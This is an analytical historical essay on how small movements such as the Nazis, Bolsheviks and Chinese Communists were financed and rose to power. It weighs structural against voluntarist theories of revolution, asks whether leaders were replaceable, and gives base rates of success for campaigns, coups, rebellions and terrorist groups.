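The German army was the Nazi Party's most useful patron in the party's first two years. The army kept Hitler on its payroll until the end of March 1920, so he could spend his time speaking for the party without finding another job. That December the party bought a Munich newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, for 120,000 marks. About half the money came from army funds, through General Franz von Epp.

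The historian Henry Turner spent more than fifteen years studying who paid for the Nazi Party's later growth. According to The New York Review of Books (1985), he found that most of the money came from members and sympathizers, and that big business gave most of its political subsidies to the Nazis' right-wing rivals. Meyers, in *Notes on German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler*, lists some of the party's funding methods from Turner's book. Most storm troopers bought their own uniforms. The SA endorsed razor blades, margarine and a brand of cigarettes in return for a share of the profits, and its men pressed tavern owners not to stock competing brands. The party also charged admission to rallies and then collected donations inside. Conze and Wilkinson (1935), in *Why Fascism?*, reported that a seat near the front at a big meeting cost the equivalent of an English pound.

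Schönbach (2024), in *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists*, argues that Turner badly underestimated business support. His earliest example is a gift of 100,000 marks in 1927 from the coal magnate Emil Kirdorf, about as much as the Nazi Party's estimated budget for the year. He cites three witnesses as independent, but two of them, Joseph Goebbels and Albert Speer, heard the story from Hitler. The third was an industrial lobbyist, so the gift is plausible but not certain.

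Schönbach traced 665,000 marks in gifts to the Nazis in 1932 from industrialists in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region. Members' dues that year came to about 4.8 million marks, seven times as much. His higher figure, 34 percent, compares the gifts only with the share of dues that went to national headquarters. The true total of gifts was probably higher, because donors hid their payments. The Ruhr mining association financed a secret political fund with a levy on every ton of coal, and it began regular payments to the Nazis in the spring of 1931. Alfred Hugenberg, who led the rival DNVP, soon complained about these payments.

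Schönbach also estimates that the party spent 34 million marks in 1932, and infers that only the very rich could have paid what its dues did not cover. This inference leaves out the party's income from rally tickets, collections and cigarettes, as well as its debts. The gifts he traced would have covered only about 2 percent of such a budget. If industry had been willing to pay the rest, the party would hardly have been so short of money at the end of the year.

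Businesses gave far more after Hitler became chancellor. On February 20, 1933, he spoke to industrialists and bankers at Göring's residence in Berlin. Göring asked them to help pay for the March election, which he said would surely be the last for ten years and probably for a hundred. They set up a campaign fund of 3 million marks, more than four times what Schönbach could trace from the Ruhr for all of 1932.

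Ferguson and Voth, in *Betting on Hitler* (2008), studied 751 firms on the Berlin stock exchange. About one in seven had ties to the Nazis, usually through a manager or board member who had given money, advised the party or lobbied for Hitler's appointment. These firms made up more than half of the market's value. Between January and March 1933 their shares gained 5 to 8 percent more than those of other firms, though they had done no better in the two months before. This is good evidence that many large firms had such ties and that investors expected them to be profitable. It doesn't show how much the firms had given, and some made their first known contribution at the February 1933 meeting. Without the firms whose sole tie was that meeting, the estimated gain is only slightly smaller.

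### Moscow's subsidy to the Chinese Communists

The Chinese party's early finances are much easier to establish, because it reported them to the Comintern. In late 1920, before the founding congress, the Communist group in Shanghai could not afford to send one man to Guangzhou, and a young member had to help with 15 yuan. Chen Duxiu, the party's leader, reported in June 1922 that the party had spent 17,655 yuan since the previous October. The Comintern had supplied 16,655 of that, or 94 percent, and the party had raised the rest itself. More than half of the spending went to organizing workers. Chen may have wanted the party to look needy, but the Comintern knew how much it had sent.

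The subsidies continued after the Nationalists' purge of 1927. The Comintern assigned the party at least $38,000 for the first half of 1928 and $128,205 for the second, according to Comintern letters in the second part of Yang Kuisong's *Overview of Moscow's Financial Aid to the Chinese Communist Party* (2004). In the first part, Yang writes that regular funding ended in the early 1930s, when the party's leaders moved from Shanghai to its bases in the south. After that the party asked for money when it needed it, and Moscow sent some until near the end of the war with Japan. Most party historians in China had believed that Moscow sent little except books and medicine after 1935.

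Party branches had to adjust as the money from above shrank. Dai and Li (2024) describe local branches in Jiangxi collecting dues and donations, telling members to take jobs, and spending less on meetings. Liu and Tong (2019) call the Comintern's funding enormous and its help vital to the party's survival and growth. Tong was a Chinese diplomat, so the claim doesn't come only from the party's enemies. The fifty or so members of 1921 had few resources of their own, but a foreign government was paying nearly all their expenses.

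### Did money bring growth or follow it?

| Money | Share of income | Evidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Treasury, 1915: 2 million marks for revolutionary propaganda | Unknown | Good for the approval, poor for who got it | Bolsheviks underground | About 24,000 Bolsheviks in early 1917 |
| Comintern, 1921–22: 16,655 yuan | 94% | Strong | 50 to 57 members | Fewer than 1,000 members in January 1925 |
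| Kirdorf, 1927: 100,000 marks | About a year's budget | Fair | Nazis a fringe party | 2.6% of the vote in May 1928 |
| Ruhr industry, 1932: at least 665,000 marks | Equal to 14% of dues | Good, but only a minimum | Nazis already had 18.3% of the vote | 37.3% in July, 33.1% in November |
| Business fund, February 1933: 3 million marks | Unknown | Strong | Hitler already chancellor | 43.9% in March |

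None of the early money produced rapid growth. The Chinese Communists had relied on Comintern funds for more than three years before the Shanghai shootings of May 1925 brought in thousands of recruits. The Bolsheviks, by their own count, had 79,000 members by the end of April 1917, too soon after Lenin's return for new German money to have done much. Chiang Kai-shek had more foreign money than either party and still lost to the Communists. But early backing could keep a small group going until an opportunity came, and could pay for a full-time speaker, a newspaper or organizers to take advantage of it. The Chinese Communists probably needed that help. The case that the Bolsheviks and the Nazis needed it is weaker, because both could raise money from their own supporters.

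The larger business gifts to the Nazis followed their success. The mining association began its regular payments about six months after the party's breakthrough in the September 1930 election, and the 3-million-mark fund came after Hitler took office. Investors responded to the party's prospects too. Ferguson and Voth found that shares in firms connected to the party also jumped in summer 1932, when Hitler seemed close to becoming chancellor, and lost about half of that gain after Hindenburg turned him down.

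If a movement won its backers over, their backing supports premise 1, that it rose mainly by persuasion and organization. The Nazis did this to some extent. Hitler talked with the industrialist Kirdorf for several hours in 1927, and Kirdorf then had him write a pamphlet for other industrialists. Later the party told different audiences different things. In 1930 its members of parliament proposed nationalizing the large banks, while Göring and others assured businessmen that such talk was not serious. Businessmen had reason to listen to these assurances because the Nazis had already won votes. Hitler told his economic adviser Otto Wagener to keep their radical plans secret until the party was in power.

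The Bolsheviks and the Chinese Communists did less to earn their foreign backing. Germany wanted Russia out of the war and would have helped almost anyone who could bring that about. Parvus, not Lenin, devised the scheme and persuaded German officials to pay for revolution. The Comintern's agents helped found the Chinese party, so it had Comintern money almost from the beginning. The party also did little to earn the weapons and shelter it later got in Manchuria, which depended on what suited Stalin.

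Germany got less control for its money than its officials expected. Pearce describes how indignant they were when the new Russian government began calling on German soldiers to revolt. In December 1917 Lenin's cabinet issued a decree, *Support of World Revolution*, that promised money to left-wing labor movements in all countries. Germany had its own revolution in November 1918, although defeat in the war did far more to cause it than Russian money did.

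## Did leaders make these outcomes, or did crises?

The Bolsheviks and the Chinese Communists won during crises that other people had caused, so it is unclear how much their leaders had to do with it. German and Comintern money caused neither the tsar's fall nor Japan's invasion of China. Scholars of revolution have given two broad answers: the structural theory, that revolutions succeed mainly because states break down, and the voluntarist theory, that they succeed mainly because of what leaders and movements choose to do. The dispute matters for premise 3 of the argument from history, that someone can set out to repeat such a rise, because a person can copy Lenin's decisions but can't recreate the First World War.

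### States that broke down first

The American sociologist Theda Skocpol set out the best-known version of the structural theory in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which compares France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China from 1911 to 1949. She summed up the theory with "Revolutions are not made; they come," a line from the abolitionist Wendell Phillips.

Skocpol had already explained the mechanism in her 1976 article *France, Russia, China*. She starts with countries where royal officials and a landowning upper class ruled the peasants together. The state needed the landlords to help keep order in the countryside, and they needed its soldiers to help collect rent. Then stronger foreign rivals forced the state to spend more on its army. The peasants had little more to give, and the landlords could often block taxes on themselves. Some governments reformed in time, as Japan's did. Others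 ran out of money or lost a war, and their officials and armies stopped functioning. Peasants had always had grievances, but now they could revolt without soldiers coming to stop them. Skocpol argues that organized revolutionaries could have much effect only then.

Skocpol checked this against revolutions that failed, and her best comparison is between Russia in 1905 and in 1917. The country had the same tsar in both years, much the same landlords and peasants, and many of the same revolutionaries. In 1905 the government ended its war with Japan, kept the loyalty of most of its troops and used them to put down the revolution. In 1917 the troops in the capital joined the revolt. In *Happy Anniversary?*, a review of Skocpol's book forty years on, Lawson (2019) argues that her failed cases were too unlike the successful ones to prove much. That is a fair criticism of her comparison with Prussia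 in 1848, but less so of the Russian one, which compares the same country twelve years apart.

Jack Goldstone's explanation of state breakdown, in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), begins with population growth. When population grew faster than harvests, prices rose and the government's taxes bought less. More sons of elite families competed for about the same number of posts. Wages fell, and towns filled with young people who had little to lose. Goldstone scored these three pressures (on state finances, elites and ordinary people) and multiplied the scores, so a country with almost no pressure of one kind counted as fairly safe even if the other two were severe. He thought ideas and leaders mattered more after the breakdown, when people were deciding what would replace the old state.

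The Bolsheviks and the Chinese Communists fit this account well, but the Nazis don't, because the German state never collapsed. Police stopped Hitler's attempted coup in 1923, and the president appointed him chancellor in 1933. The depression discredited Germany's governing parties without destroying the institutions of government, so a movement can find an opportunity even in a state that still works.

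### Revolutions that people made

Voluntarists reply that structural theorists leave out most of what revolutionaries do. Lawson points out that in China, one of Skocpol's own cases, about thirty years of Communist agitation came between the fall of the dynasty and the revolution's victory, and that the Bolsheviks had a well-developed strategy. Other countries had the right conditions but no revolution. Germany in 1919 and 1923 had a lost war, desperate public finances and armed communists, yet the communists lost both times. A structural theorist can answer that the German army still obeyed its commanders, but the theory then needs a way to tell, before fighting begins, whether an army will obey.

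The political scientist Eric Selbin emphasized leaders' choices in *Modern Latin American Revolutions* (1993), which compares Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Grenada. He distinguished building new institutions from getting people to believe in the revolution, and argued that leaders' decisions explained why some governments managed one and not the other. He also stressed the stories people tell about earlier rebels, which organizers can use to make a new revolt seem possible. Much of this evidence concerns what revolutionaries did after taking power, so it is less useful for explaining how they took it.

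Che Guevara, who fought beside Fidel Castro in Cuba, wrote that revolutionaries need not wait for the right conditions, because a small band of guerrillas can create them. Castro had landed in Cuba in December 1956 with about eighty men and soon had only about twenty, yet the dictator Fulgencio Batista fled two years later. Guevara tried to start a similar war in Bolivia in 1966 with about fifty men. Hardly any peasants joined him, and Bolivian soldiers captured and killed him the next year. He had more experience by then and used a similar method, which suggests that conditions in Cuba had contributed more to the victory there than he thought.

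Iran was the hardest case for Skocpol. Her book came out the year a mass movement led by an elderly cleric, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, overthrew the shah. Soon afterwards, in her article *Rentier state and Shi'a Islam in the Iranian Revolution*, she admitted that the revolution had surprised the supposed experts, including her. The blog post *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran* (2014) quotes her list of what didn't fit her theory. The shah had more than 300,000 soldiers and police, and they became useless to him without any defeat in war or pressure from abroad. She wrote that if any mass movement had ever deliberately "made" a revolution, this one had. The movement was also based in the cities, whereas peasants had been crucial in France, Russia and China.

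Skocpol attributed the Iranian revolution to both the shah's weakness and his opponents' strengths. His government relied on oil money and had few close ties to any part of society. The merchants and craftsmen of the old city quarters had their own incomes, and their mosques gave them places to meet and a network of clerics that the government didn't control. Shi'a Islam also gave them a story about dying in a just fight against a tyrant. She insisted that none of this would have produced a revolution without a "vulnerable state". But if a rich government with an undefeated army can count as vulnerable, the term is little help in predicting which governments will fall.

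### Why revolutions take people by surprise

Even Khomeini did not expect to win when he did. Kuran (1989) reports in *Sparks and prairie fires* that in the spring of 1978 Khomeini told close associates the shah would suppress the unrest, while saying the opposite in public. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. The CIA had judged the shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he fled. Lenin, in Zurich, did not expect the tsar's fall either, and three days before it happened the British ambassador in Petrograd reported some disorders, "but nothing serious".

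The economist Timur Kuran's explanation is that people who hate their government hide it. In his model, someone with private opinion *x* who declares opinion *y* in public gets a benefit of

R(*y*) + N(*y* | *x*).

The first term is the reward or punishment for being known to hold *y*, and it improves as more people take the same side. The second is the comfort of being honest, which is greatest when *y* equals *x*. Neither term includes the chance of changing the government, because one person's effect on the outcome is too small to influence their decision. Each person therefore has a threshold, which is how large the opposition must be before they would rather join it than pretend to support the government. The more someone hates the government, the lower their threshold.

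Suppose ten people, A to J, each join a protest once a certain number of others have joined.

| Situation | Thresholds, from A to J | Who protests |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Nobody |
| A's threshold falls to 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | All ten |
| A's falls to 0 and C's rises to 3 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | A and B |
| Everyone's threshold is 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nobody |

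At the start, A and B would each join a protest if one other person were protesting, but no one will go first. Then the police insult A, whose threshold falls from 1 to 0. A protests alone, which is enough for B to join. Two protesters are enough for C, three for D, and so on until even J, who needs nine, has joined. Nobody else's opinion has changed. In the third row, C is slightly more cautious, so the protest stops at two people. In the last row, everyone is close to revolt, but no one protests.

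To predict the protest, an observer would need to know every threshold exactly, and people have good reason to hide theirs from pollsters and the police. Knowing the average threshold wouldn't help, since the first and third rows have the same average but different results. Afterwards, when everyone has admitted what they think, the revolution looks inevitable. Kuran suggests that new leaders, remembering how quickly the old government lost its support, then repress even people who fought for them.

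Organizers can still help by going first, making it safer for others to follow, or showing people how many others agree with them. Kuran describes leaders as people with an unusual ability to detect and expose a government's weakness. But they can't tell beforehand whether their society resembles the second row or the third, and finding out may get them killed.

An analyst can find thresholds to fit almost any outcome once it is known, so the model explains why revolutions surprise people better than it explains any particular revolution. Kuran limited it to sudden collapses and excluded long civil wars. It therefore fits February 1917 and Iran but not the Chinese Communists' twenty-eight-year rise to power. It also does not fit the Nazis' election gains, because voters with a secret ballot had no need to hide their views.

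### Was Lenin replaceable?

In an 1898 essay, Georgi Plekhanov, who did more than anyone to bring Marxism to Russia and later opposed Lenin, made the classic argument that leaders are replaceable. He wrote that if a falling brick had killed Robespierre in January 1793, someone else would have led his party, and it would have lost power a few months earlier or later. He also argued that if a bullet had killed Napoleon in Italy in 1796, another general would have taken over the failing republic, because the propertied classes wanted order and France had plenty of ambitious soldiers. In 1789, before the revolution opened careers to them, one of Napoleon's future commanders was a dyer, another an actor and a third a fencing master.

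Plekhanov thought people miss this because of an "optical illusion". Once Napoleon had become military ruler, no one else could show that they would have done the job just as well. Historians then credit him with power that came from the position.

Plekhanov allowed that individuals change the details of events, though not their "general trend", but he counted large differences as details. He said a more peaceful general might not have united Europe against France, and might have died in a palace instead of on Saint Helena. Plekhanov thought this mattered little because the French middle class would have come out on top anyway, but it would have mattered to the generals. Shaw (1988), in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, finds his treatment of individual influence more insightful than his treatment of free will. Even a sound argument about trends, however, doesn't show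 who will end up in office, and if France had many potential Napoleons and room for only one, most of them were going to fail.

The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1943) argued in *The Hero in History* that a society may badly need a great leader, but nothing guarantees that one will appear. He recalled how William James teased the philosopher Herbert Spencer by asking whether, if Shakespeare had died in infancy, another mother in Stratford would have produced a duplicate. A.A.B. (1943), in a hostile Marxist reply called *The Philosophy of History and Necessity*, tried to show that each economic system since ancient Rome had led to the next by necessity. Even if that were true, no one could have used it to predict who would win in Petrograd in a particular month.

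Hook distinguished two kinds of leader who change history. The eventful man happens to be in the right place to do something many others could have done, like the Dutch boy in the story who put his finger in the leaking dike. The event-making man changes the course of events through exceptional intelligence, will or character. The Spectator's *Analysis of the Hero* (1945) gives Constantine as an example of the eventful man and Lenin as an example of the event-making man. Constantine's conversion mattered because he was emperor, whereas Lenin had no office and had to win arguments. Hook thought the February revolution was inevitable but the October revolution depended on Lenin.

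Leon Trotsky, who directed the October rising, held much the same view, which is unusual for a Marxist. In his *History of the Russian Revolution*, he doubted that the party would have found the right course in time without Lenin. In his 1935 diary, written in exile, he said that October would have happened without him if Lenin had been there, but not if both had been absent, because the other Bolshevik leaders would have prevented it. He argued that the party might eventually have produced another leader with the same policy, but by then the opportunity would have gone.

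Isaac Deutscher, Trotsky's sympathetic biographer, objected in *The Prophet Outcast* (1963) that Trotsky had fallen for what Plekhanov called an optical illusion. Lenin seemed indispensable because his authority had kept others from growing into his role. Deutscher added that revolutions later succeeded in China and Yugoslavia under men he considered smaller figures. He also complained that if one man had been indispensable to the greatest revolution in history, the cult of the leader would not be so absurd. That complaint shows only that he disliked the conclusion. China and Yugoslavia are better evidence, but the Communist parties in both countries could learn from Lenin's revolution, and the Chinese party also had Soviet money and advice.

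The record of 1917 supports parts of both views. The New York Review of Books, reviewing Robert Service's biography of Lenin, answers "yes and no" to whether Lenin was indispensable. He had built a party with the will to seize power. But the country was sliding toward a power vacuum after February, and it had enough other committed revolutionaries to improvise such a party.

Lenin's influence is clearest in who governed after October, because the attack he insisted on gave the Bolsheviks sole control instead of a place in a socialist coalition. He made as much difference the following winter, when most leading Bolsheviks opposed peace on Germany's terms. In February 1918 he threatened to resign, and the Central Committee accepted the terms by seven votes to four, with four abstentions. Without that vote, the German army might well have taken Petrograd.

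Lenin was also lucky. In December 1907 he nearly fell through the ice while escaping from Finland with drunken guides. On his way to join the rising in October 1917, he met a government patrol, which apparently took him for a drunk and let him go. In August 1918 he survived two bullets from a would-be assassin. According to Castelar's (2016) review of *Historically Inevitable*, a collection of essays on such turning points, its editor, Tony Brenton, concludes that Russia could have avoided Bolshevism but would probably have had another dictatorship. Castelar doubts that another dictatorship was likely, since democracy has sometimes taken hold in countries that seemed to lack the conditions for it. Both agree that another outcome was possible, and under most of the alternatives Lenin would not have ruled Russia.

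### Was Hitler replaceable?

Henry Turner, a historian of the Nazis' finances, argued in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) that Hitler's appointment was avoidable almost until it happened. It depended on choices by Papen, Schleicher, Hindenburg and a few people around them. Turner thought the most likely alternative was a military government, which would have been authoritarian but would not have led to a world war or the Holocaust. In Hook's terms, these were eventful men. They had little support of their own, but they could appoint the chancellor or influence the choice.

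Ian Kershaw, in *Hitler 1889–1936: Hubris* (1998), puts more weight on German society. He uses the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charismatic authority, which depends on what followers believe about a leader as well as what the leader is like. After a lost war and years of crisis, many Germans wanted a national savior, and the Nazi Party offered them one. Kershaw argues that the First World War made Hitler possible. But he thinks it very unlikely that Germany under anyone else would have built the same police state, been in a general European war by the end of the 1930s, or gone on to genocide. On this account, someone else could more easily have taken Hitler's place during his rise than after he took power.

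Two episodes help show whether another Nazi could have risen as Hitler did. In 1924, while Hitler was in prison and the party was banned, his followers split into quarreling groups. No one else could unite them, and most came back to him in 1925. But the ban would have damaged the party under any leader, so the split can't be attributed to Hitler's absence alone. In August 1932, Hindenburg and Papen offered Hitler the vice-chancellorship, and he turned it down. Gregor Strasser, the party's chief organizer, came to believe that it should compromise. Under Strasser, the Nazis might have joined a government as junior partners and lost support along with it. Hitler's refusal led to the chancellorship only because Papen later feuded with Schleicher.

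Someone else might therefore have won nearly as many votes in the depression, especially since Hitler's speeches had so little measurable effect. It is harder to name another Nazi who would have kept the party together and held out for the chancellorship. Hitler himself could easily have died in 1930, when a heavy truck hit the car he was riding in and stopped just in time to avoid crushing it.

### A test on rulers who were shot at

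Any claim about how much one leader mattered depends on a guess about what would have happened without that leader. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007) measures the effect of removing a leader across many countries by comparing assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Comparing countries that lost a leader to an assassin with all others would be misleading, because assassins are more active in troubled countries. Once someone has fired a gun or set off a bomb, a few inches or minutes often decide whether the leader dies. In November 1939, a bomb exploded behind the speaker's platform in a Munich beer hall about thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. He had left early because bad weather forced him to take a train instead of flying.

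Jones and Olken collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 killed their target. When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year than when the autocrat survived, and the change tended to last. The assassination of democratic leaders had no comparable effect. Part of the gap may arise because autocrats who survive an attack tighten their control. The result is still good evidence that who leads a dictatorship can matter a great deal.

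The study provides little evidence about founders, because the leaders in it already had armies, police forces and the power to appoint people. Killing one of them removes both a person and the arrangements that depended on him, and the study can't show how he reached office. Someone like Hitler in 1919 or Mao in 1921 would not appear in the data, because neither led a country. A fair test for founders would need a sample of many small movements that lost their leaders early and by chance, and nobody has assembled one.

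The movements in this history differed in how much they depended on their founders. Christianity spread after the Romans executed Jesus, and Jan Hus's followers took over much of Bohemia after he died at the stake. The Nazis fell apart when Hitler was merely in prison. A movement probably survives the loss of its founder more easily if its members are loyal to a teaching and have other capable leaders. Survivorship bias weakens the comparison, though, because followers of other executed preachers may have gone home and left no record.

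### How both theories can be true

Even if no outsider can win without a crisis, a leader can determine which outsider wins. Lenin believed something like this. In 1920 he wrote that a revolution needs a nationwide crisis, in which the lower classes no longer want to live in the old way and the upper classes can't carry on that way. He had built a party to be ready for such a crisis but had no plan for producing one.

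Suppose an outsider can take power only during a serious crisis, and a country has a 20 percent chance of one in the next twenty years. Suppose also that if the crisis comes, an outsider party with an average leader has a 5 percent chance of taking power, and one with a brilliant leader has a 30 percent chance. The average leader's party then has an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percent, and the brilliant leader's party has 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent.

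A brilliant leader makes success six times as likely, so a voluntarist who studies the winners will find brilliant leaders among them. But 94 percent of brilliant leaders fail, mostly because no crisis comes. Greater skill can't raise the chance of success above 20 percent. A party can also improve its chances by surviving and waiting. Over three such periods, a brilliant leader's party would have about a 17 percent chance of winning at least once. Lenin's party survived from one revolution to the next, and the Chinese Communists barely survived.

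If the structural theory is right, an ambitious outsider can prepare for a crisis but can't choose when it comes. The voluntarist theory leaves more room for planning, though Guevara's death in Bolivia shows the risk of relying on a method that worked elsewhere. Kuran's model falls between the two. Someone may be able to set off a revolt in a country that is already close to one, but only if the hidden anger already exists, and even a well-informed organizer would have to guess how close the country was.

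Kershaw returned to the question in *Personality and Power* (2022), a study of twelve European leaders. He concluded that individuals have the greatest effect during or just after an upheaval that has broken the existing structures of rule. On this view, leaders' influence is greatest in circumstances they have little power to create.

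## How many similar movements failed?

If leaders matter most during upheavals they did not create, many people with talents like Lenin's must have spent their lives in parties that never gained power. Few of them have biographers. Because the argument from history draws almost entirely on people who succeeded, it is open to survivorship bias.

### What a list of winners can't show

Political scientists call a related mistake "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they share the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990) gave an example in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments tightly controlled labor unions, and many scholars concluded that weak unions helped growth. Geddes scored countries across the developing world from 1 to 4 for labor repression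 and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Slow-growing countries had repressed labor just as often as fast-growing ones.

The same could be true of gifted speakers. Suppose 1,000 movements try to take power and ten succeed, nine of them led by a gifted speaker. Here are two invented versions of the 990 that failed.

| | Losers with a gifted speaker | Success rate with one | Success rate without one |
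|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking skill matters | 99 of 990 | 9 in 108, about 8% | 1 in 892, about 0.1% |
| Speaking skill makes no difference | 891 of 990 | 9 in 900, or 1% | 1 in 100, or 1% |

Both rows have the same ten winners, so someone who studied only the winners could not tell which row was true. Even in the first row, more than nine in ten gifted speakers fail.

### How often do attempts succeed?

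*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) covers 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national government or win independence for a territory. Among the campaigns that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded, meaning that they achieved their goal within a year of their peak. Since 2010, the success rate has fallen to 8 percent for violent campaigns and below 34 percent for nonviolent ones.

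These rates are for movements that were already large. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign since 2010 has involved 1.3 percent of the country's population. In Germany in 1933, that would have been about 850,000 people, which was the Nazi Party's membership in the month Hitler became chancellor. A campaign can also succeed without its organizers taking power. Protesters brought down Omar al-Bashir in Sudan in April 2019, but generals replaced him.

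Coups succeed about as often as nonviolent campaigns. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts, of which 227, just under half, succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. The list includes only attempts by soldiers or other people inside the state, so it would leave out an outsider's attempt like Hitler's 1923 putsch. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) found that civilians led few of the 474 coups it studied up to 2020. Powell added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 to the 1950 to 2010 paper's list and announced substantial revisions, so the totals may change.

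The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which runs to early 2026 and covers a wider range of events, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Of the attempts, 54 percent succeeded, or 41 percent if conspiracies count as failures. Researchers find more failures the earlier in an attempt they start counting. They still miss plotters who lost their nerve and told no one, and they may count plots that governments invented as an excuse for repression.

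Rebels do worse than coup plotters. *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war* (Wedgwood Young and Florea, 2025) cites estimates that rebels have won between about 10 percent and a third of civil wars since 1945, depending on what counts as victory. The lowest estimate agrees with data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. The program records a conflict only if fighting kills at least 25 people in a year, so rebels whom the police arrest before they can fight don't lower the rate.

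*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) comes closest to counting small groups. It covers 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, nearly two-thirds of which had fewer than 100 members. Of the 268 groups that ended and whose members mostly gave up terrorism, 27 (10 percent) had achieved their goals. The rate falls to about 7 percent if it includes another 136 groups that broke up while their members continued terrorism elsewhere. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, but groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely did.

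Most of the 27 winners had narrow aims, and Jones and Libicki think terrorism usually had little to do with the result. No group that wanted a social revolution had won, and neither had any religious group. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group, overthrew the Syrian government in late 2024, as *The political integration of armed groups in a changing global security landscape* describes, but by then it had an army and had governed part of the country for years.

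Nobody has a reliable success rate for new religions. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society cites a 1995 count of more than 1,500 religious groups in the United States, about half of them unconventional, and adds that the vast majority of new religious movements are small. That count includes only groups that still existed. Stark (1998) points out in *The Basis of Mormon Success* that sociologists who studied new religions closely had almost always picked ones that had failed or soon would. He considered the Mormons a rare chance to watch one succeed.

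| Kind of attempt | Success rate | What it took to be in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent campaign, 1900–2019 | 51% | A mass following |
| Violent campaign, 1900–2019 | 26% | A mass following |
| Coup, 1950–2010 | 50% | A position inside the state |
| Civil war since 1945 | 10% to 33% | Enough deaths in battle |
| Terrorist group, 1968–2006 | 7% to 10% | Violence that reached the news |

The German Workers' Party had none of these things when Hitler joined in 1919, and neither did the Chinese Communists in 1921. All of these rates are therefore too high for a movement that starts from nothing.

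### Four persuasive failures

Hus, Musaylima and the Taiping leaders won devoted followers but failed. Four other failures show what else a persuasive leader can lack. These failures are not typical, because most groups fail before anyone hears of them.

Girolamo Savonarola, a friar from Ferrara, preached in Florence in the early 1490s that God was about to punish Italy. In 1494 a French army invaded, the ruling Medici family fled, and many Florentines decided Savonarola was a prophet. He held no office, but his sermons helped shape the new republic's constitution, and his followers burned mirrors, playing cards and paintings in public bonfires. The pope, who wanted Florence to give up its alliance with France, excommunicated Savonarola in 1497 and later threatened to punish the whole city.

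In April 1498 a rival friar challenged Savonarola's side to walk through fire to prove that God supported him. A crowd waited for hours while the two sides argued about the rules, but then it rained and the trial never took place. The next day a mob attacked Savonarola's convent, and in May the government hanged him and burned his body. Niccolò Machiavelli, who lived in Florence at the time, concluded in *The Prince* that armed prophets succeed and unarmed ones come to ruin. Luther was also unarmed, but he had a prince's protection.

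The Anabaptists of Münster, radical Protestants who baptized adults, were persuasive, organized and armed, but they had no ally outside the city. In February 1534 they won control of the council of this walled German city. Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem whom they believed to be a prophet, drove out people who refused baptism. The local bishop besieged the city, and at Easter Matthys rode out with a few men, expecting God to save him, and was killed. Jan van Leiden, a tailor in his twenties, took over, introduced polygamy and declared himself king. Thousands of people kept defending the city through more than a year of siege and hunger. But Dutch officials stopped boatloads of sympathizers on their way to join them, and Lutheran princes helped the Catholic bishop. The city fell in June 1535.

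The German revolutionary Karl Liebknecht was a famous orator, and his ally Rosa Luxemburg was one of the best writers in European socialism. In January 1919 they had just turned their Spartacus League into a Communist Party. When the government dismissed Berlin's left-wing police chief, a huge crowd filled the center of the city. A revolutionary committee debated for hours without telling the crowd what to do, and most people went home. The troops the committee had counted on stayed neutral. The Social Democratic government sent in the Freikorps, volunteer units under former army officers, who put down the rising in about a week and murdered Liebknecht and Luxemburg.

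In April 1919 a group that included the playwright Ernst Toller proclaimed a soviet republic in Munich, and Communists under Eugen Leviné took it over six days later. The elected Bavarian government had fled to another town, and farmers stopped sending food to Munich. Tens of thousands of troops recaptured the city in early May, killing hundreds of people.

The Bolshevik and German Communist risings both had eloquent leaders and took place in countries that were losing or had just lost a war. But the Bolsheviks in October 1917 had a majority in the Petrograd Soviet and the support of the garrison, and the German revolutionaries had neither. Germany's workers' and soldiers' councils had voted in December 1918 to hold a parliamentary election. The new German government had also already ended the war, so the Communists could not win over soldiers by promising peace.

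Aum Shinrikyo began in Japan in the 1980s under Shōkō Asahara, a nearly blind former yoga teacher. He taught a mixture of Buddhism, other mystical beliefs and predictions of a world war that only his followers and people with great karma would survive. He was unusually good at getting educated people to devote their lives to him, including physicists and a heart surgeon. But when Asahara and 24 of his followers ran for parliament in 1990, they all lost. He had more success in Russia soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Jones and Libicki, the group won 30,000 to 40,000 followers there in three years, helped by lavish spending and reported payments to officials.

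In Japan the group stockpiled more than 200 kinds of chemicals. A law that protected religious organizations made the police cautious about investigating it. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people and injuring more than 5,000. Two days later the police raided 25 of the group's sites. They arrested Asahara in May, and by mid-1996 they had arrested more than 400 members. Aum had money, scientists and nerve gas, but it was attacking a stable government that most Japanese did not want to overthrow.

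### Working out the odds

Nobody knows how often a tiny group takes over a country. A quarter of violent mass campaigns succeed, but the rate for tiny groups could be very low because most may never grow that large. Suppose one in 100 tiny groups reaches 1,000 members and one in 25 of those grows into a violent mass campaign. Both figures are guesses, but if a quarter of those campaigns won, one tiny group in 10,000 would take power.

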